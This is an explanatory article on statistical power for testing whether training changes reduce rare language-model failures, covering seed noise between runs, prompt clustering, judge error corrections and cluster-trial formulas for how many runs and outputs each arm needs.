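# Statistical power for detecting the effects of training changes on rare model failures

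## Rare failures, training changes and the noise between runs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. It matters to developers of large language models when they change how they train a model and want to know whether the change reduced a particular failure, such as making up citations or complying with dangerous requests. Many of these failures are rare, so counting them requires many outputs. Training is also partly random, so two models trained with the same procedure and data will fail at different rates. A developer who sees fewer failures after a change therefore has to determine whether the change was responsible or the second model would have had fewer failures anyway.

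Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 outputs. Its developer suspects a batch of training documents, trains a new model without it, and hopes the rate has fallen by half, to 1 in 2,000. Removing the documents is a *training intervention*, a deliberate change to the data, the reward or another part of the training recipe. The original rate of 1 in 1,000 is the *base rate*. It is meaningful only for a stated mix of prompts, since it might be far higher on prompts written to provoke the model. A *run* is one execution of training, which yields one model. The runs with the change make up one *arm* of the experiment, and the runs without it make up the other. *Seed noise* is the variation between runs of the same recipe, named after the seed, the number that starts a training program's random-number generator.

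The developer could conclude that removing the documents mattered when it did nothing (a *false positive*), or fail to detect a real halving of the failure rate (a *false negative*). By convention, researchers accept a false positive in 5% of experiments on changes that have no effect and aim for 80% power, which means missing one in five real effects of the size they planned for. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that low power also makes exaggerated findings more likely. If only an apparent drop of at least 80% would pass the test, a true halving passes only when chance exaggerates it, and the developer then records a drop of at least 80%.

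High statistical power is hard to achieve when failures are rare. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no failures at the old rate and a 61% chance at the new one. Sampling more outputs solves this problem and takes little compute, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs with different seeds.

### What the experiment should estimate

Finding that one model fails less often than another does not by itself show that removing the documents reduces failures, because that is a claim about the training procedure, not about two particular models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 retrained copies of the language model BERT and made the same distinction, noting that a finding about one trained model need not hold for the procedure that produced it. It summarized a procedure by its average performance over random seeds.

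For the chatbot, the intervention's effect is the difference between the average failure rates of the old and new recipes. Each average covers every model the recipe could have produced, across all seeds and other chance variation in training. If the developer's hope is right, the difference is 5 failures per 10,000 outputs. Nobody can train all those models, so the runs in each arm serve as a sample of them.

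The developer partly decides how much "could have produced" covers. If an intervention adds 5,000 synthetic examples, the developer may want to know whether that particular file helps, or whether the method of writing such examples helps. The second claim is broader, and testing it means generating a new file for each run. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) goes furthest in this direction. It treats the data set itself as a random draw and counts the tuning of training settings as part of the procedure.

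An average can also hide how failure rates vary between runs. Nine runs with 2 failures per 10,000 outputs and a tenth with 82 average out to 1 in 1,000, though no run is close to that rate. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, saw something similar when they repeatedly trained an agent that operates a computer. On their hardest task, the runs seemed to fall into two clusters, with roughly a 30% chance of a bad run, and they argue that a mean and standard deviation are the wrong summary there. The evidence is ten runs on one task. Still, a developer who can train only once might reasonably care more about the chance of a bad run than about the mean. The mean is still the natural default because it gives the number of failures to expect from the next model.

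A developer choosing which of two finished models to release does not need to account for seed noise. Users will encounter only the released model, so it makes no difference to them whether its lower failure rate came from the data or from luck. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) covers a similar decision, whether to ship one candidate system, and the noise in its offline tests comes from the limited number of tasks and of trials per task. Seed noise matters once the developer wants to keep the document filter for the next model or tell anyone else that the filter works. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ranked 25 sets of pretraining data by how often jailbreak prompts broke the resulting models. When they judged two data sets by one model each, the order was the reverse of the one given by the six-model averages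 in 23.4% of comparisons.

### Why the run is the unit of replication

Four runs of the unchanged recipe might produce models with true failure rates of 6, 9, 11 and 14 per 10,000 outputs, an average of 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the spread is plausible. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, gives results for three seeds trained on identical data, which had 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of one behavior test.

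If a developer draws 100,000 outputs from the first of the four models and 100,000 from the last, about 60 failures will turn up in one set and 140 in the other. Under a standard test that treats the outputs as independent trials, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is well under one in a million. The two models do differ, but no training change caused the difference. Had the better model come from the run without the suspect documents, the developer would have reported a 57% drop in failures. Drawing more outputs makes this worse, because two runs hardly ever have exactly the same true failure rate. With enough outputs, almost any pair of models will show a statistically significant difference, and a false-positive rate that should be 5% climbs toward 100%.

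Counting repeated observations of one thing as independent tests of the treatment is called *pseudoreplication*. An evaluation makes this mistake when it counts thousands of outputs from one model as thousands of tests of the training recipe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an engineering example, in which a single simulation run that tracks a million network packets is one experimental unit with a million observations.

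One standard design in biology closely resembles a training experiment. A researcher gives a substance to pregnant animals and measures the effect in their offspring. Littermates share a mother much as outputs share a model, so the sample size is the number of treated mothers. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, checked 200 published studies of this design. Only 22% had replicated the right unit, 46% had committed pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell. Their rule is that "sample size is where you randomise". Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, applies the same rule to two cages of four mice, with one drug for each cage, and counts a sample size of two regardless of the number of mice. A developer applies a training change to a run, so the sample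 size is the number of runs.

Lazic and colleagues stress that no later analysis can repair the wrong choice. With one run per arm, researchers can't estimate how much runs of the same recipe differ, so they have nothing to compare the apparent effect with. This is easy to overlook. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training sets to fix a disappointing accuracy score. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any difference between data sets that they had been interpreting. They write that their earlier reasoning had rested on the untested assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score.

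One or two runs per condition are still common in research on training data, and for large effects that can be defensible. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for individual skills and then restored it, with only one run for many conditions. Their chess models regained a skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, counting from when the signal returned. Seed noise would have to be extraordinarily large to produce a gap of that size. Halving the rate of a rare failure is a much smaller effect, and ordinary seed noise may be enough to produce it.

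Separate runs also have to be independent. Lazic and colleagues want experimenters to apply the treatment to each unit separately, because a wrong dose in a shared water bottle reaches every animal in the cage. Similarly, one faulty data file can affect all ten runs that use it. Ten fine-tuning runs from a single pretrained model test the change on that model only. Chang and colleagues found that two safety-trained copies of one pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreak prompts, while copies of separate pretraining runs failed on noticeably different ones. If the developer trains the old arm in March and the new arm in June, after a software update, the effects of the update and the intervention cannot be separated. Krishnamachari advises shuffling the order of trials on laboratory testbeds, and the same advice applies to training runs.

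### Where the randomness enters

A neural network starts from random parameter values, its *initialization*, and then works through the training data in a shuffled order. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists both among the things that change the outcome. One random seed often sets both, so researchers who want to separate their effects have to vary one at a time. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues did this in *Signal and Noise* (2025) with models of a billion parameters. They also found that scores vary from one saved checkpoint to the next near the end of training, so a model's score depends partly on when the developer stops.

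Training on another 5,000 examples from the same generator would have produced a somewhat different model. Bouthillier and colleagues found, on five tasks with small models, that redrawing the training set changed performance more than a new initialization or a new data order did. Sahu and Pandey attribute about half of the variance on their hardest task to the data draw, and at most a tenth on any task to the training seed. A developer who repeats training ten times with new seeds but the same data file doesn't measure the variance from the data draw. This is fine for a claim about that file, but it understates the uncertainty of a claim about the method used to produce the file.

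Fixing every seed does not make a run repeatable, because part of what is called "seed noise" comes from the hardware. Graphics processors sum long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between executions. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total. Such small differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this mechanism and cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the initial parameters leads to a vastly different final model. To test repeatability directly, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their billion-parameter models twice more, with the same seed and identical starting weights. The prompts that broke the new copies matched those that broke the original only slightly better than the prompts that broke a model with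 another seed did.

Measurement adds its own randomness, both from the model's answers and from the choice of prompts. A language model normally samples each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a dangerous one on the next. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. In the second case, the developer learns almost nothing from resampling the same prompts and needs new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources prediction noise and data noise, and allows an evaluator to ignore data noise only when the listed questions are all that anyone cares about, as with a driving test whose questions are public. More training runs can't make up for too few prompts either. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which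 tested game-playing agents on 64 maps, found that for one agent no number of training seeds could reach a precision of 5 percentage points, because the small set of maps already contributed more error than that.

Finally, a *judge*, often another language model, has to label each output as a failure or not. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) broke down the variance in one safety benchmark with three judge models. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and disagreement between judges over particular items for another 17%, while asking the same judge again contributed less than half a percent. Collecting more outputs does not reduce the variance from the choice of judge.

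A judge's mistakes also inflate the measured failure rate when failures are rare, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains, in the context of content moderation, that false alarms matter more than misses for rare events. If a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 sound outputs, then in a million outputs at the chatbot's base rate it flags about 900 real failures and 1,000 sound outputs. When the true failure rate halves, the judge flags about 450 and 1,000, so the measured rate falls by only 24%. Human labels on a sample of outputs can be used to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them, provided those rates are the same in both arms. They may differ if a change to the training data makes the chatbot's refusals longer or blunter,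 because this may alter how often the judge misreads them. More runs would not remove the resulting bias.

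## How many outputs one pair of models needs

The chatbot's developer now has two finished models, an old one trained with the suspect documents and a new one trained without them. For now, we ignore how training produced them and assume that each output from the old model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a failure and each output from the new one a 1 in 2,000 chance, independently of the other outputs. A few lines of algebra then give the number of outputs the developer needs.

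### When no failures turn up

A developer samples 1,000 outputs from the new model alone, finds no failures, and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% cutoff, the developer can reject any rate for which this probability is below 0.05, so the highest rate not rejected solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

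This is the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean outputs, the upper 95% bound is 0.3%, three times the old model's failure rate. A different confidence level changes only the numerator, which is 4.6 for a 99% bound. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also advises them to check how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect, since a count of zero may only mean that nobody looked.

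With 3,000 clean outputs the bound drops to 0.1%, and the developer can say that the new model probably fails less than once in 1,000 outputs. But a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean outputs, so a test that allows no failures will usually miss an improvement of this size.

### Comparing two counts

More often both models fail a few times, and the developer has to compare the counts. A failure rate estimated from n outputs varies around the true rate p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the difference between two such estimates is the sum of their variances, and the square root of that sum is the standard error. A two-sided 5% test counts a difference as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For 80% power the true difference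 has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the outputs needed from each model:

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 47,000 outputs per model for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 4,700 for rates of 1% and 0.5%. When failures are rare, the 1 − p terms are close to 1, so the formula for detecting a halving simplifies to roughly 47 divided by the base rate. At any low base rate, the developer therefore needs enough outputs to expect about 47 failures from the old model and 24 from the new one.

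Detecting smaller improvements takes far more outputs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. At the chatbot's base rate, a drop of 20% takes about 350,000 outputs per model, and a drop of 10% takes about 1.5 million. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth normal curve. A standard correction raises the 47,000 to about 51,000. A developer who tests only for a decrease needs about 37,000 instead of 47,000, before any correction.

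### What a clean benchmark is worth

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the *likelihood ratio* to calculate how much a clean result on such a benchmark should shift belief. Here, the ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model has the higher failure rate, divided by the probability if it has the lower one. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no evidence for either rate.

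A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs has a 59% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts. For a model that fails once in 2,000, the chance is 77%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore respond to 520 prompts without a failure by lowering the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Higher rates take far fewer prompts to tell apart, even when one is still twice the other. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them tenfold. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reductions take 1,386 and 4,602 prompts.

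Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can move belief within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. As Kaur argues, benchmarks are still useful despite this ceiling. At a 1% failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Below about 1.3 in 1,000, which is close to the chatbot's rate, a single failure is stronger evidence, but at 1 in 1,000 it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 1.54.

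The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% failure rate and 9,204 at 0.1%.

All of these numbers are small compared with 47,000, but they measure how strong the evidence from a clean result would be, not the chance of getting one. If a model's failure rate has halved, a clean run long enough to cut the odds tenfold will happen only about one time in ten. A power calculation also has to account for the other nine times, when at least one failure appears. Kaur similarly distinguishes between certifying one model and comparing two. At a 1% rate, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%,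 while detecting a halving takes 4,670 per model. AdvBench would have only about 23% power for that comparison, even with a one-sided test.

Every one of these figures, Kaur's and the 47,000 alike, assumes independent trials. Real sets of prompts rarely satisfy that.

### Families of similar prompts

People who build benchmarks often start from a few dozen templates and paraphrase each one into a family of similar requests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a family, it will probably give one to the next too, so ten paraphrases contain less information than ten unrelated requests. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much less. It is the share of the variance in individual outcomes that comes from which family an output belongs to. With a base rate of 1 failure in 1,000 outputs, ρ is 0 if every family fails at that rate, and 1 if one family in 1,000 fails every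 time and the others never do. If one family in 100 fails on 10% of its outputs and the rest never fail, the base rate is the same and ρ is about 0.1.

With m outputs in each family, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of one family's outputs. This is the total of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each covariance being ρ times as large as a variance. If the outputs were independent, the total would include only the m variances. With ρ at 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for families of 10 prompts and 3.4 for families of 25. With families of 25, the chatbot's developer would need about 160,000 outputs per model to get the same precision as 47,000 independent outputs.

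Repeated samples from one prompt also form a family, and their results are usually closely correlated. This correlation matters when the developer decides how to divide 47,000 outputs among prompts. If ρ is 0.1 among samples from the same prompt, the choices compare as follows.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 1 | 1 | 47,000 |
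| 4,700 | 10 | 1.9 | 24,700 |
| 470 | 100 | 10.9 | 4,300 |
| 47 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 470 |

Samples from a single prompt never give more information than 1/ρ independent outputs, which is 10 here, no matter how many the developer draws. Adding prompts therefore usually helps more than drawing more samples from each one. The developer may still want more than one sample per prompt, because good prompts may take a lot of work to write and estimating ρ requires at least some repeats.

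The loss can be large in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that become harmful in general after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. It treats the prompt, rather than the output, as its unit of inference because outputs from one prompt are correlated. One condition had 2,100 outputs from 83 prompts, a handful of which were sampled far more heavily than the rest. In that condition, 27.7% of outputs were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. The interval would have been roughly 26% to 30% if the outputs had been independent. Judging by the widths, the 2,100 outputs carried about as much information as 175 independent ones, though the three training seeds may account for some of the extra spread. A rare failure might cluster more or less strongly than this common one, so the developer has to estimate ρ for the failure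 being tested.

Reports often leave out the information readers need to make the adjustment. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate that matters for deployment because users receive responses.

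Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision. A prompt that tends to cause failures raises both models' failure counts, so part of its effect cancels in the difference between them. If the intervention halved the failure rate on every prompt, this pairing would remove four-fifths of the variance that comes from the choice of prompts. The analysis has to compare the models prompt by prompt, because a test that pools all the outputs loses this benefit.

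Repeated sampling makes more sense when the developer cares only about a fixed list of prompts. Even then, sampling every prompt equally is wasteful, because prompts on which the model fails about half the time need many more samples than those on which it always or never fails. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a short pilot on every task and then took more samples from the tasks whose results varied most. Across 107 pairings of a model with a benchmark, this cut the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average, depending on the budget. Their tasks were mostly mathematics, science and programming questions, on which models often fail. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a short pilot would find no failures on most prompts, so it would give little indication of where more samples are needed. Importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples risky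 prompts and then reweights the results, suits rare failures better.

### What judge errors cost

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. The judge in the earlier example missed 10% of real failures and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 sound outputs. Putting the failure rates that such a judge would measure into the sample-size formula shows how many more outputs are needed because of each kind of mistake.

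| Judge | Measured rate, old model | Measured rate, new model | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.100% | 0.050% | 47,000 |
| Misses 10% of failures | 0.090% | 0.045% | 52,000 |
| Flags 0.1% of sound outputs | 0.200% | 0.150% | 110,000 |
| Both of these errors | 0.190% | 0.145% | 130,000 |
| Flags 0.5% of sound outputs, misses none | 0.600% | 0.550% | 360,000 |

False positives increase the number of outputs needed more than misses do. Misses remove the same share of real failures from both models, while false positives add noise without adding any difference between the models. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, five of every six flags on the old model are wrong, and halving the real failures lowers the measured rate by only 8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026)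 describes how Pinterest's engineers tune the judge's instructions to produce as few false positives as possible while still catching an acceptable share of violations.

The developer can also correct the measured rate afterwards. Suppose the judge catches a share r of real failures and flags a share f of sound outputs. If the true failure rate is θ, the measured rate is rθ + f(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

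θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, the developer has people label a subset of the outputs and compares their labels with the judge's to estimate r and f. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost power, because it multiplies the difference between the models and the noise around it by the same factor. The required number of outputs is still 360,000.

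The correction also adds uncertainty, because r and f are only estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, with one term for the judged outputs and one for each of the two error rates. For rare failures, the false-positive term is the largest. If f is 0.5% and people have labelled 1,000 sound outputs, the standard error of f is 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate being measured. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 500,000 human labels. Without the judge, people could reach that precision by labelling a random sample of about 100,000 outputs. The paper also derives when a corrected judge beats human labelling for the same number of human labels. For a rare failure and a judge with no misses, the false-positive rate must be below the failure rate, but this judge's false-positive rate is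 five times the failure rate.

Correcting a judge's estimates with too few human labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalog. For the film catalog, human labellers had found only three titles that did not exist. After correction, three of the four estimated rates were below zero.

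An alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the judge's average and subtracts the average error that people found in the labelled subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, but with the chatbot's figures the gain is only about 1%. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are poor. In large samples it is always at least as precise as using the human labels alone, but with this judge it would save only about a sixth of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction still has one advantage for rare failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it stays unbiased when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, so the developer can estimate r from a few hundred known failures collected elsewhere.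 This works only if the judge flags those failures as often as it flags the chatbot's own.

When the judge misses very few failures, a much more efficient method is to have people check every output it flags. With 47,000 outputs per model, the judge with a 0.5% false-positive rate would flag about 280 outputs from the old model and 260 from the new one. Having people check these roughly 540 outputs would remove the false alarms and bring the requirement back to 47,000 outputs per model. Pinterest does something similar on a smaller scale. When its measured rate jumps, experts review the flagged items that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real.

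Human reviewers also miss more positives when positives are rare, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls the prevalence effect. This effect should be weaker in a set of flagged outputs where one in six is a real failure than in a random sample where one in 1,000 is. But reviewers who know that the judge flagged an output may lean toward agreeing, so it makes sense to mix in unflagged outputs and hide both the judge's verdict and the model's identity.

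Checking the flagged outputs also doesn't show how many failures the judge missed. If people read 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures, then by the rule of three, missed failures could still be as common as 1 in 1,000, which equals the base rate. Smaller audits leave more uncertainty. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers looked at 25 answers that a judge seemed to have flagged wrongly and found no false alarms. The false-alarm rate among such cases could still be up to about 12%.

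A correction with shared error rates is valid only if the judge errs equally often on both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for two models could even give a confident estimate that the better model was worse. When failures are rare, a much smaller mismatch can distort the comparison. If the false-positive rate is 0.50% on the old model and 0.45% on the new one, the measured failure rate falls by as much as if real failures had halved. Detecting that difference directly would take about 300,000 human-labelled sound outputs per model. Checking every flagged output avoids the problem because it removes each model's false alarms separately.

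Confidence intervals are also too narrow if they ignore error from the choice of judge, which more outputs don't reduce. Messing tested whether ordinary 95% confidence intervals, based on one judge and one wording of its instructions, contained the average over several judges and wordings. By 2,000 comparisons only 78% did, because the intervals kept narrowing around one judge's result. Some of this error cancels when the same judge scores both models, unless the judge reacts differently to the two models' styles.

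### What the comparison leaves out

Suppose the developer collects 47,000 independent outputs per model, labels them reliably, and finds a significant difference. This shows that one model fails less often than the other, but the training change may not be the reason, because the best and worst of the four invented runs differed by even more with the same recipe. The outputs from one run form a group, just as the outputs from one family of prompts do, and this comparison has only one run for each recipe.

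## Combining variance between runs with variance within them

Medical researchers often have to assign a treatment to whole groups, such as a new type of mosquito net to villages or new training to hospitals, and then test individual villagers or patients. People in one village share the same mosquitoes, so their results tend to be similar. Statisticians call such a study a *cluster randomized trial* and have worked out how many villages it needs and how many people in each. A training experiment has the same structure, with runs in place of villages and outputs in place of villagers, so the chatbot's developer can use the same mathematics.

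### A failure rate for every run

The statistical model has two levels. At the upper level, each training run has a true failure rate, P, drawn from a distribution whose mean is the base rate, p. At the lower level, the finished model produces n outputs, each of which fails independently with probability P. Given P, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, as in the comparison of two finished models.

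The *relative spread*, c, is the standard deviation of P divided by its mean. Trial statisticians call it the coefficient of variation. If c is 0.5 and the base rate is 10 failures per 10,000 outputs, the true rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 5 per 10,000. The four invented runs with 6, 9, 11 and 14 failures per 10,000 have a relative spread of about a third. Most of the examples below assume that c is 0.5, because measuring it for a real recipe requires repeated training.

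A run's measured failure rate varies for two reasons, and the two variances add:

variance of one run's measured rate = c²p² + p(1 − p)/n

The first term is the variance of the true rates between runs, and the second is the sampling variance within a run. The exact formula also subtracts c²p²/n, which is negligible here. With 10,000 outputs per run, the two standard deviations are 5 and 3.2 per 10,000, and they combine to give a total standard deviation of 5.9. With a million outputs per run, the sampling standard deviation falls to 0.3, but the standard deviation between runs is still 5.

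Variation between runs can be much larger than variation within them. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains language models on mathematics problems, reports that the variation between training seeds is about fifty times the variation from resampling one model's answers. Three runs of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same test.

### Two shapes for the spread

The variance formula needs only the mean and relative spread of P. To simulate an experiment or fit the model to data, the developer also has to choose the shape of P's distribution, and there are two standard choices.

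The *beta-binomial* model gives P a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation between outputs from the same run is 1/(a + b + 1). For any rare failure, a is roughly 1/c². For the chatbot with c at 0.5, a is about 4 and b is about 3,990.

In the *logit-normal* model, the log-odds of failure, ln[P/(1 − P)], are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. When failures are rare, the odds almost equal the rate, so ln P is also nearly normal and c² is close to e^(σ²) − 1. A relative spread of 0.5 corresponds to a σ of 0.47.

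If the two models have the same mean and the same c, they have the same variance, and with plenty of runs they lead to the same sample size. They differ in how often extreme runs occur. This difference hardly matters at c = 0.5. At c = 1, about 1 run in 10 has less than a tenth of the average failure rate under the beta-binomial model, against about 1 in 100 under the logit-normal. A run with more than ten times the average rate occurs once in 22,000 runs under the beta-binomial and once in 1,400 under the logit-normal. The two models would therefore give a developer who worries about an occasional terrible run very different estimates of that risk, and no practical number of runs would show which model is right.

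The two models also tend to be used with different assumptions about what an intervention does. In the logit-normal model, it is natural to assume that the change shifts every run's log-odds by the same amount. For rare failures, this multiplies every run's rate by the same factor and leaves c unchanged. Users of the beta-binomial often hold the intraclass correlation fixed instead, as *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* does for the two arms of a medical study. For rare failures that correlation is about c²p, so if p halves, a c of 0.5 has to rise to 0.71.

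Fitting the wrong model can bias the estimates. Harrison (2015), in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models*, tested the logit-normal and beta-binomial models on simulated counts of hatching lizard eggs. The logit-normal model gave biased estimates when the data came from a beta-binomial process. The beta-binomial model did reasonably well on both kinds of data, though it tended to underestimate effects when the data weren't beta-binomial. Harrison recommends fitting both and treating disagreement as a warning. However, he fitted the beta-binomial model to only one data set per scenario, and his hatch rates were far higher than 1 in 1,000, so the size of the bias may not be the same for rare failures.

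Some recipes fit neither shape. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, on 2,000 examples from a hallucination data set. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the acceptable level, and several scored close to chance. The variance formula still holds because it doesn't depend on the shape, but c can be very large. In the earlier example, where nine runs had 2 failures per 10,000 and the tenth had 82, c is 2.4. By the formula derived next, detecting a halving of that recipe's average failure rate would take at least 226 runs per arm.

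### How many runs each arm needs

Suppose each arm has K runs with n outputs each. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance by K. The intervention multiplies the mean failure rate by r, so the new arm's mean is rp, and a halving means r = 0.5. Assume for now that c is the same in both arms. Since p is small, 1 − p can be dropped, and the variances of the two arms add up to

variance of the difference = [c²p²(1 + r²) + p(1 + r)/n] / K

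A two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs a true difference of 2.80 standard errors, as it did for two finished models. The true difference is p(1 − r). Squaring both sides gives p²(1 − r)² = 7.85 × the variance above, and solving for K gives

K = 7.85 × [c²(1 + r²) + (1 + r)/(np)] / (1 − r)²

This formula is a standard result for cluster trials. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, add one cluster per arm to correct for treating the averages of a few clusters as normally distributed. For a halving of the failure rate, the formula reduces to about 39c² + 47/(np), with the same 47 as in the earlier calculation for two models.

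The table gives the number of runs per arm needed to detect a halving at the chatbot's base rate, rounded up and without the extra run.

| Relative spread, c | 1,000 outputs per run | 10,000 | 100,000 | No limit on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all runs identical) | 48 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 87 | 44 | 40 | 40 |

If all runs had identical failure rates, only the total number of outputs would matter, and the developer could collect all 47,000 from one model per arm. When c is 0.5, the developer needs at least 10 runs per arm, however many outputs they draw. Very small run counts in the table, such as the 3s, are too low because the formula assumes that c is known and that the averages are normally distributed.

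The minimum number of runs per arm rises quickly as the drop to be detected gets smaller. At c = 0.5 and with no limit on outputs, detecting a 90% drop takes 3 runs per arm, a 20% drop takes 81, and a 10% drop takes 356.

### Why more outputs stop helping

In the formula, n appears only in the product np, the expected number of failures per run. Within one arm, the sampling variance equals the variance between runs when np is 1/c². At c = 0.5, that is 4 expected failures, or 4,000 outputs at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At 40 expected failures, the sampling variance is only a tenth of the variance between runs, so more outputs from the same models would barely improve the comparison between recipes.

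The minimum number of runs doesn't depend directly on the base rate. The developer needs the same 10 runs whether a failure happens once in 100 outputs or once in 1,000, though the rarer failure requires ten times as many outputs per run. Rarity could still increase the number of runs needed if rarer failures vary more from run to run, relative to their average rate. *Combining statistical and dynamical modelling* (Challenger, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found a similar pattern in malaria trials, where villages differed more, relative to the average, when malaria was less common.

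When the number of runs is close to the minimum, adding one more per arm can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. At c = 0.5, an experiment with 10 runs per arm needs about 250,000 outputs from each run. With 11 runs per arm it needs 40,000, and with 20 about 4,600. Which design is cheapest depends on how much a run costs relative to an output.

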